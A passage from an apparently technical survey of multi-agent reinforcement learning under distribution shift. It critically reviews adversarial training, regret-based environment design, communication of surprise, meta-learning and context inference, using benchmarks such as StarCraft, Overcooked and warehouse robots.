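3. Add each new attacker to the archive if its behaviour is different enough from that of the most similar one there. Otherwise keep one of the two at random.
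4. Train the team against the selected attackers.

The win rates in the table are averages over six maps, with K between 4 and 8. RARL trains a policy against one learned attacker, while RAP trains it against a population of learned attackers.

| Training method | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 95% | 75% | 32% |
| QMIX with random attacks | 96% | 76% | 53% |
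| RARL | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| RAP | 94% | 80% | 70% |
| ROMANCE | 96% | 83% | 83% |

Training against attacks lowered RARL's score in ordinary battles by 8 points, while ROMANCE lost nothing on average. Yuan and colleagues suggest that attacks can help a team explore during training, which may offset the losses from playing cautiously. However, ROMANCE has an advantage in the last column because the attackers came from extra runs of ROMANCE. They were new to every team, but only the ROMANCE team had trained against attackers from the same process.

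On one map, Yuan and colleagues also raised the number of attacks beyond the eight used in training. ROMANCE's win rate fell from 82 per cent with eight attacks to 67 per cent with ten and 42 per cent with 14. RAP's fell from 64 to 14 per cent, and QMIX's from 27 to 3 per cent. Robust training still helped when there were more attacks than in training, but the protection weakened quickly.

### Noise without an adversary

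Akrout, Feriani and McLeod (2022), in *Dynamic Noises of Multi-Agent Environments Can Improve Generalization*, used randomness from the simulation itself instead of an adversary. They trained two versions of a controller that chose between lockdown, social distancing and staying open during an epidemic. One version trained on equations for the average course of the disease, and the other on a simulation of individuals who infect one another by chance. When the infection rate changed, the version trained on the simulation lost 2.3 per cent of its reward, while the one trained on equations lost about 8 per cent.

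Adding arbitrary noise to the equations had the opposite effect. That controller chose lockdown more than 99 per cent of the time and earned a negative average reward. Realistic noise therefore seems more useful than arbitrary noise, but the evidence is weak. Only one agent was learning, and Akrout and colleagues appear to have tested each controller in the type of simulator it had trained in, so some of the difference may come from the simulators.

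### Regret as a different worst case

Looking for the lowest return works poorly when the task is impossible in some environments. For example, the uncertainty set might also include a warehouse with a blocked exit, where every policy earns −30 and training cannot improve the return.

| Policy | Dry floor | Wet floor | Blocked exit | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive fast | 10 | −20 | −30 | −30 | 26 |
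| Always drive slowly | 6 | 6 | −30 | −30 | 4 |

The two policies now have the same lowest return, which both get when the exit is blocked. An adversary that minimises return would always propose the blocked exit, and the robots would learn nothing from it. Regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return, is zero there because no policy can do better. Driving fast has its largest regret on the wet floor, where the team can improve.

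In unsupervised environment design, a generator proposes environments where the policy's regret is high, and the policy trains on them. If the process reaches an equilibrium, the policy's largest regret is as small as possible. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) describes two common versions. PAIRED trains a second agent and estimates regret as the second agent's return minus the policy's. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates environments at random and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further training.

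The weak point of regret-based training is its estimate of regret. Calculating true regret requires knowing the best achievable return, which *TRACED* (2025) describes as infeasible in complex environments. If both of PAIRED's agents fail in a difficult but solvable warehouse, PAIRED estimates zero regret, as it would for an impossible warehouse. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, especially as environments grow, and proposed an estimate that performed better.

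### MAESTRO: choosing the opponent and environment together

In a multiplayer game, an environment's difficulty depends on the other players. Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate this with made-up regret values for three opponents and four environments.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
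| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Opponent C and environment 3 have the highest average regret, but pairing them gives a regret of only 0.4. The agent can learn the most from playing opponent A in environment 1, where its regret is 0.6.

MAESTRO saves earlier copies of the learning agent as opponents and keeps a separate list of high-regret environments for each. It favours the opponent whose list contains the highest-regret environment, but gives every opponent some chance of selection. The agent then either practises in an environment from that opponent's list or tries a new random one. The agent learns only from the listed environments, and MAESTRO uses the new ones to update the list.

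Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on 13 laser-tag levels and 21 car-racing tracks, all designed by people and left out of training. It beat six combinations of older methods for choosing environments and opponents. In a comparison covering four levels and three tracks, it also beat specialists trained directly on the test environment.

Both games have two players with opposed interests, and the proofs cover only that case. An opponent that exposes a weakness is useful practice, but a teammate that lowers the score may just be incompetent. Regret could in principle filter out hopeless teammates too, since even the best policy does badly with them. You et al. report that their approach outperformed MAESTRO and other methods in Overcooked.

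### The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge

*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) tested environment design on cooperative teams. Its generators place walls, pots, ingredients, plates, serving points and cooks on a grid. After about 400 million training steps, the cooks had to work in the five standard kitchens, which they had never seen. The table gives results for the best of three network designs, with both cooks using the same policy.

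| Choice of training kitchens | Average return in the standard kitchens |
|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 |
| PLR | 0.7 |
| ACCEL, which edits high-regret kitchens | 0.6 |
| PAIRED | 13.1 |
| Trained on the standard kitchens | 216.8 |

Each soup was worth 20 points, and even the cooks trained with PAIRED delivered less than one per episode on average, though they delivered at least two in 14.6 per cent of episodes. With unfamiliar partners, they often did only slightly better than an agent acting at random. Ruhdorfer and colleagues observed that the training methods tended to settle on open, simple kitchens, which gave the cooks little practice in narrow corridors.

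Jha and colleagues object that the benchmark does not prevent unsolvable kitchens, whereas CEC's generator ensures that the cooks can reach everything they need. Ruhdorfer and colleagues state that none of the benchmark's generators checks whether a kitchen can be solved, although Molinghen and colleagues had described it as accepting only kitchens with some joint solution. Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that about a quarter of the random kitchens were unsolvable, and they leave it to the design method to avoid them.

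The objection is fair, but it probably doesn't explain most of the failure. Random training still included about 300 million steps in solvable kitchens, yet the cooks scored 4 points, compared with 217 for specialists. Ruhdorfer and colleagues reply that CEC was trained on variations of the test kitchens. When they retrained CEC and tested it on 32 other layouts, it averaged 0.46. PAIRED averaged about 20 on transformed layouts, so each method does badly on the other side's test. A decisive experiment would use a generator that produces only solvable kitchens and isn't based on the test kitchens.

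### Non-object shifts and the edge of the set

Robust training does not require the environment to be described as a list of objects. Its uncertainty set can directly include changes such as wet floors, new rewards or faulty sensors, so it is better suited to many shifts that don't involve objects than training only with varying numbers of objects. However, the robust Markov games described here keep the same agents, states and actions throughout the set, so they don't cover adding another robot, which would change all three. Environment generators can vary layouts, but only by rearranging the parts their designers supplied.

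The designer must also decide what the set contains. Suppose a wet floor makes robots slide one cell too far on 10 per cent of moves. A total variation set with a radius of 0.1 includes this floor even if the designer didn't anticipate it. But the set also includes a warehouse where robots jump to the worst possible place on 10 per cent of moves, so the policy is trained against that too. If the robots slide on every move, only a radius of 1 is large enough. The adversary can then choose any next state whatever the robots do, so planning ahead becomes pointless.

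A set defined by the probability of sliding, for example from 0 to 20 per cent, avoids these impossible events and reduces performance less. But someone must think of sliding in advance, just as they must think of adding friction to an object list.

No theorem described here covers environments outside the set, although the experiments show some benefit there. ROMANCE helped against more attacks than it had trained with, and ERNIE's training with disturbed observations helped when car speeds and road networks changed. These were fairly small changes to a familiar task. Training a robot for slippery floors and faulty sensors would still not teach it to deliver the oldest request first if the rules changed to require that.

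## Adapting after an unforeseen change

When a warehouse changes in a way that training did not cover, a team of robots may still recover by adapting during deployment. The robots can keep learning, which updates the policy's weights. They can also infer the hidden context by estimating what has changed from recent history, while the weights stay fixed. Or they can communicate, so that the first robot to encounter the change warns the others. Many methods combine these approaches.

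| Needed at deployment | Further learning | Inferring the context | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Yes | Only if the method uses rewards as evidence | Only if the messages guide further learning |
| Time | Usually many episodes | From a few steps to several episodes | A step or more per message, once one robot has met the change |
| Exploration | Trying new actions, some of which will fail | Actions whose results differ between contexts | At least one robot must run into the change |
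| Channel between robots | No | No | Yes |

A simulator supplies the reward at every step, but in a real building someone must install a system that detects each delivery and reports it to the robots. Exploration can also reduce the reward. In the wet-floor example, a robot without a friction sensor that has learned to drive slowly can find out that the floor has dried only by driving fast. A failed test earns −20 and a fast run on a dry floor earns 10, compared with 6 for driving slowly, so the floor must stay dry for seven runs to make up for one failed test.

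### How the Unexpectedness Encoding Scheme works

*Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the earlier criticism of object lists, combines communication with further learning. In its Unexpectedness Encoding Scheme (UES), each robot does the following at every step t:

1. It predicts its current observation from its previous observation, its previous action and the messages it had by then: ô(t) = f(o(t−1), m(t−2), a(t−1)).
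2. It subtracts the real observation from the prediction: x(t) = ô(t) − o(t).
3. It compresses this difference with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one shortens a list of numbers and the other tries to restore it. The shortened list is the first half of the message.
4. It chooses a few binary digits as the second half. Training treats each digit as an extra action and reinforces it with the reward.
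5. It broadcasts both halves, and the other robots receive them with their next observation.

For example, if a robot expects an empty cell ahead and finds a shelf, the entry for "shelf ahead" is 0 − 1 = −1. The message encodes the difference itself and not just its size, so it can in principle distinguish an unexpected shelf from an unexpected robot. In practice, the method first uses a random projection to map each observation to 64 numbers, then subtracts those.

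The prediction and compression networks, which produce the first half of each message, train without reward, so that half may describe a harmless surprise in detail. Min Whoo Lee and colleagues add a second half, trained with reward, to include information that matters to the task. Each half has five numbers. When they tested either kind of message alone, they gave it ten numbers to keep the message length the same.

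### Two robots in a changed warehouse

The experiment used two robots in a modified RWARE warehouse, with episodes of 50 steps and three obstacles that moved every 1,000 steps. After 10 million training steps, the robots trained for another 10 batches of episodes in one of two new warehouses, either Goal-Shift, which has extra goal tiles, or Shelf-Shift, which has the shelves moved towards the walls. If a batch holds ten episodes, as the listed batch size suggests, the extra training lasted 5,000 steps, or 0.05 per cent of the original training.

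The table gives shelves delivered per episode, averaged over five runs, with the relative drop from the training score in brackets.

| Method | Training | Goal-Shift | Shelf-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners, no messages | 2.16 | 2.04 (6%) | 1.34 (38%) |
| Reward-trained messages only | 2.12 | 2.04 (4%) | 1.33 (37%) |
| UES messages only | 2.21 | 2.04 (8%) | 1.25 (43%) |
| Both kinds of message | 2.51 | 2.29 (9%) | 1.45 (42%) |
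| MAPPO, central training | 2.54 | 2.45 (4%) | 1.31 (48%) |

The combined method delivered more than the independent learners in both new warehouses, and Min Whoo Lee and colleagues conclude that it adapts robustly. But its lead shrank from 0.35 deliveries before the change to 0.25 in Goal-Shift and 0.11 in Shelf-Shift, and both times it lost a larger share of its score than the independent learners did. The results therefore give more support to the claim that the messages help robots learn the original task than to the claim that they help robots adapt. In Shelf-Shift, the combined method's lead over MAPPO was smaller than the variation between MAPPO's runs.

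Even the lead in training may not come entirely from the messages. Many reinforcement learning methods add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping actions varied, which encourages exploration. The combined method used a bonus weight of 0.05, while the independent learners and the two single-message versions used 0.01. Deliveries are rare in this warehouse, so more exploration could have raised the score without any messages. Running the independent learners with a weight of 0.05 would show how much of the lead comes from the larger bonus.

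Every score fell in Goal-Shift, even though the change was supposed to make the task easier. This may be because the robots' observations don't include goal tiles. The missing information also weakens UES, because a new goal next to a robot causes no prediction error. The robot could notice the new goal only if it happened to carry a requested shelf onto it.

The paper's scoring may also exaggerate the drops, because it compares the highest score each method reached in training with its average score over the episodes after the change. A control group that trained for the same 10 batches in the unchanged warehouse would show how much of each drop comes from this difference.

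The paper gives no score from before the extra training either, so it does not show how much the robots improved after the change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt without changing their weights, suggests that benchmarks should measure competence before a change, the immediate drop in performance, the speed of recovery and the reuse of old experience when earlier conditions return. The first three measures would be just as useful here.

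### Communicating surprising rewards

An earlier method looks for surprise in the rewards instead of the observations. Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, use the example of taxis that warn one another about blocked roads. They first called the signal confusion and later misalignment. If Q is the agent's estimate of future return, the expected reward for one step is the fall in that estimate:

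r̂ = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a′), and misalignment = |r − r̂| / r.

If the estimate falls from 10 to 8, the agent should have just earned 2. If it earned 1 instead, the misalignment is |1 − 2| / 1 = 1.

In the simplest version, each agent broadcasts its most misaligned experiences, and the others add them to the stored experience they learn from. In two other versions, agents learn to send symbols that would have reduced either their own misalignment or the group's. Keren and colleagues also tested social influence, an older method that does not use surprise. In it, agents choose the messages that most affect what others do next.

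The researchers tested the methods in a taxi game and two apple-picking games, Cleanup and Harvest. Partway through training, they added walls, moved apples or passengers, or changed the starting positions. The agents then kept learning. The table shows the share of their earlier reward that groups kept after the largest changes.

| Communication | Cleanup | Harvest | Taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
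| Broadcasting misaligned experiences | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Symbols to reduce own misalignment | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Symbols to reduce the group's misalignment | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Social influence | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Here, unlike in the UES experiment, the groups that communicated kept a larger share of their reward. But social influence did about as well as the methods that used surprise, so the benefit seems to come from communication in general. The results also varied widely between runs. The communicating groups earned more on average before the change in nearly every case, so it is less of a concern that a low starting score made their share look high.

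Min Whoo Lee and colleagues object that misalignment depends on the reward from a single step, which may be noisy, and leaves out long-term value. They are right about noise. Suppose a taxi fare is 5 or 15 with equal probability. An agent with perfect estimates expects 10, so its misalignment will always be 1 after a low fare and 0.33 after a high one, even if the environment never changes. The formula also divides by the reward, so it is undefined when the reward is zero, as it is on most steps in a warehouse.

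The point about long-term value is only partly right, because the expected reward comes from two estimates of long-term return. A signal based only on observations can also miss a change in rewards. If the warehouse starts giving double the reward for urgent shelves, a misalignment signal can detect the change at the first such delivery, while UES may not detect it at all. Min Whoo Lee and colleagues did not include misalignment among the five methods they compared, so it is unclear which signal works better in their warehouse.

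### When a prediction error is misleading

Random events cause prediction errors even in a familiar environment. A UES robot sees a 3 × 3 square, so each step forward brings three new cells into view. It can use its map coordinates to learn where the shelves usually stand, but it cannot predict where the obstacles have moved or which of the newly visible shelves are requested. A teammate that receives the robot's prediction error therefore has to learn what error is normal before it can recognise a real change.

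The other common source of misleading errors is a change in a teammate's policy, which can look like a change in the dynamics, as *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. CECP's next-state prediction has the same ambiguity. In UES, the prediction uses the teammate's last message but not its action, so if robot 2 starts to take a new route, its position may differ from what robot 1 predicted. Robot 1 then broadcasts this error to robot 2, whose new route caused it.

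This can easily happen during the extra training in a new warehouse, because both robots are changing their policies. No test changed only the teammate, so the experiment does not show whether the robots can use the messages to tell a teammate's new habit from a new floor plan.

### Learning to learn from a few updates

Ordinary training looks for a policy that performs well now. Meta-learning looks for one that performs well after a few learning updates. In its inner loop, the agent adjusts its weights as it normally would:

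φ₁ = φ₀ + α × (gradient of its return).

The outer loop adjusts the starting weights φ₀ to improve the return from φ₁ and later updates. A robot that started from these weights might adapt to a new floor after only a few bad deliveries, if training had included similar changes.

In a team, the other agents are learning too. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposed Meta-MAPG, whose gradient has three parts. The first improves the current policy, the second accounts for the agent's own later updates, and the third accounts for the agent's influence on what its peers learn. An earlier method, Meta-PG, leaves out the third part.

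A small game from the paper shows why the third part can matter. Agent i has one weight x and wants to maximise xy, while agent j has one weight y and wants to minimise it. Let y start at 1 and let both agents make one update with α = 0.5. Agent i's weight becomes x + 0.5, agent j's becomes 1 − 0.5x, and agent i's return is

(x + 0.5)(1 − 0.5x).

Agent i's return is highest at x = 0.75, where it is 0.78. Meta-PG assumes that agent i cannot affect agent j's updated weight, so its gradient is 1 − 0.5x, which increases x until it reaches 2. The return there is 0, worse than the 0.5 that agent i would get by starting at x = 0.

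Kim and colleagues tested the methods in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more in any one round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. During meta-training, the agent met peers that started with various policies and learned as they played. At test, it met new peers, some from the same distribution and some from a very different one. The scores are total rewards over a series of updates.

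| Method | Familiar kinds of peer | Unfamiliar kinds of peer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-MAPG | 13.77 | 11.12 |
| Meta-PG | 6.13 | 7.60 |

Meta-MAPG scored 19 per cent lower with unfamiliar peers than with familiar ones, but was still clearly ahead of Meta-PG. Meta-PG scored higher with the unfamiliar peers, so they were not simply harder to play against. Meta-MAPG's lead shrank by more than half, which suggests that much of its advantage depended on accounting for how a familiar kind of peer would learn.

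Meta-MAPG's advantage comes from influencing its peer, which is less useful in teams. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned to cooperate at first, encourage its peer to do the same, and then exploit it. A teammate with the same reward doesn't need encouragement to cooperate. In another test, two agents controlled the front and back legs of one simulated robot, and the teammate, which had learned to run left, now had to run right. Here Meta-MAPG did about as well as Meta-PG. Both beat the two methods without full meta-learning, so preparing to learn still helped the team.

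These experiments changed only the agent's peers between training and test, not the physical environment. The agent also needs rewards and repeated attempts during deployment. In the comparison above, it played 64 episodes between updates, which would be a long delay if warehouse robots were skidding.

### Inferring what has changed

A policy that infers its context can respond to a change without updating its weights. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) describes a single agent trained to estimate hidden conditions, such as gravity, from the effects of its actions. It outperformed agents without context, and in tests beyond the training range it often outperformed agents that were given the true conditions. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) describes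 a method that infers the context from a short exploratory history without rewards. The agent still has to explore before it starts its task, and the paper's guarantee assumes that training covered the states and actions from which the test begins.

Good results under varied dynamics do not prove that an agent has inferred those dynamics. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) measures how much knowing the context would improve predictions of the next state. In one example, a hidden wind pushes an agent on a small grid towards the walls. The measure averaged 0.871 when all positions in the grid's interior were weighted equally, with 0 meaning that knowing the wind does not improve predictions. It fell to 0.620 at the positions the agent visited, because a wall stops the wind from moving the agent.

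The value of knowing the wind fell to 0.077 when Smirnov and colleagues also took into account that the agent's position is evidence of the wind's direction. An agent in the eastern corner has probably had a wind blowing east, so even a network without memory can guess the direction. When they removed this evidence by moving the agent to a random position every two steps, the value rose to 0.723. A benchmark for teams could have the same flaw. If robots on a slippery floor always end up in certain places, a policy could do well without using its history.

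*Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAICC, a method for teams that adapts over several episodes without updating its weights. During training, a network with access to the whole team's observations learns to summarise recorded episodes, and each agent's network learns to produce similar summaries from local information. In a new task, each agent searches a memory for past episodes that resemble the current one and brought high returns, then passes them to a transformer that chooses its action.

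MAICC's memory mixes old logs with new experience. In episode t of T, the share drawn from the old logs is exp(−λt/T). With λ = 2, this is 37 per cent halfway through and 14 per cent at the end. In the most varied StarCraft setting, MAICC reached a return of 14.5 by the final episode. It reached 11.2 with only the old logs and 12.2 with only new experience.

MAICC also adapted faster than the other methods to new food locations in level-based foraging and to new types and numbers of units in StarCraft. In the harder StarCraft settings, it was the only method that clearly improved from one episode to the next. These results are better than those Jing and colleagues found for methods of this kind. But Jiang and colleagues did not change the rules or the agents' sensors, and all the agents on the team had trained together.

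The theoretical guarantee also depends on training having included the test tasks. It limits total regret over the T episodes in proportion to a constant C, the largest ratio between how often a task occurs at test and how often it occurred in training. If the largest increase is for a task that is five times as common at test, C is 5. If a wet floor occurs at test but never occurred in training, C is infinite and the guarantee places no limit on regret.

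The memory schedule is another weakness when changes are unforeseen, because it depends on the episode number and not on whether anything has changed. If the floor dries after ten episodes, the agents continue to retrieve their experience of driving on a wet floor. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed schedule may not suit every situation, and suggest using a measure of uncertainty.

In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), an agent learns a set of typical strategies from recorded play and trains a response to each. With a new partner, it estimates during the episode which strategy fits best. The estimation method, called fixed share, always keeps some weight on every strategy, so the agent can switch responses quickly if the partner changes strategy. However, it can choose only among responses to the strategies it learned.

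### World models that include teammates

A world model is a network that predicts the result of an action, so an agent can compare plans without carrying them out. This reduces the need for risky trials if the predictions are still accurate after the change. For a team, the model must also predict what the other agents will do.

*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) trains each agent to infer its own goals from its own actions. The agent then applies the same inference to its teammates, assuming that they act for similar reasons. The paper tests this by replacing one agent in trained StarCraft teams with an agent from a separate training run, then allowing a little further training. MetaMind's median win rate, averaged over eight maps, was 62.7 per cent, compared with 25.9 per cent for MARIE, a world model that relies on central training.

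In the same test, a method whose agents had invented their own messages failed because the newcomer used a different code. The same could happen with UES, because its autoencoder learns its own code, which a robot from another supplier could not read.

Wang and colleagues point out that the same change in an agent's observations can have several explanations when many agents are acting. They prove that their method, MetaMind, identifies a teammate's goal correctly if the teammate's behaviour differs from the agent's own model by less than half the gap between the candidate goals. A teammate with a very different design could exceed this limit. The test also left the environment's dynamics unchanged, so it does not show whether MetaMind can distinguish a new teammate from a change in the dynamics.

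*Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes an architecture aimed more directly at this problem. It divides the model's internal state into a part for the environment, which has to reconstruct the observation, and a part for the teammate, which has to predict the teammate's next action. If the model predicted the teammate's actions correctly but the robot still skidded, this would suggest that the floor was the cause.

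The separation may be less clean in practice. The teammate often appears in the observation, so the environment part must also contain information about it. Leroy-Stone proposes the design but reports no experiments.

*Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) addresses communication failure. Its method gives each robot its own world model, which normally uses predictions from the robots before it in a sequence. During training, the order changes at random and robots sometimes skip their messages, which prepares them for lost messages at deployment. Lost messages are a non-object shift, but the designers foresaw them.

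### Changed dynamics and sensors in teams

Few team methods adapt to changes in the physical environment or the sensors. *cMALC-D* (2025) looks for one policy that works across a family of Dec-POMDPs with different transition functions. Each agent acts on its current observation alone, so it cannot use its history to work out which Dec-POMDP it is in. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) tests a broader set of changes, varying the environment and the objectives as well as the teammates and opponents, but only one agent learns to adapt.

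*DC-Ada* (2026) addresses teams whose robots have different sensors from those used in training. It freezes the shared policy, partly to preserve coordination that operators have already checked, and adapts each robot's sensing using only the team's reward. It therefore doesn't need a list of objects or messages containing the robots' raw measurements.

A single team reward gives robots little information about how to adapt. If four robots try new sensor settings at once and deliveries rise, they cannot tell from the reward which setting helped. Testing one robot at a time would make this clearer but take about four times as long. If a faulty sensor affects only one delivery in a hundred, the team may have to work for a long time before it can detect the fault from the reward.
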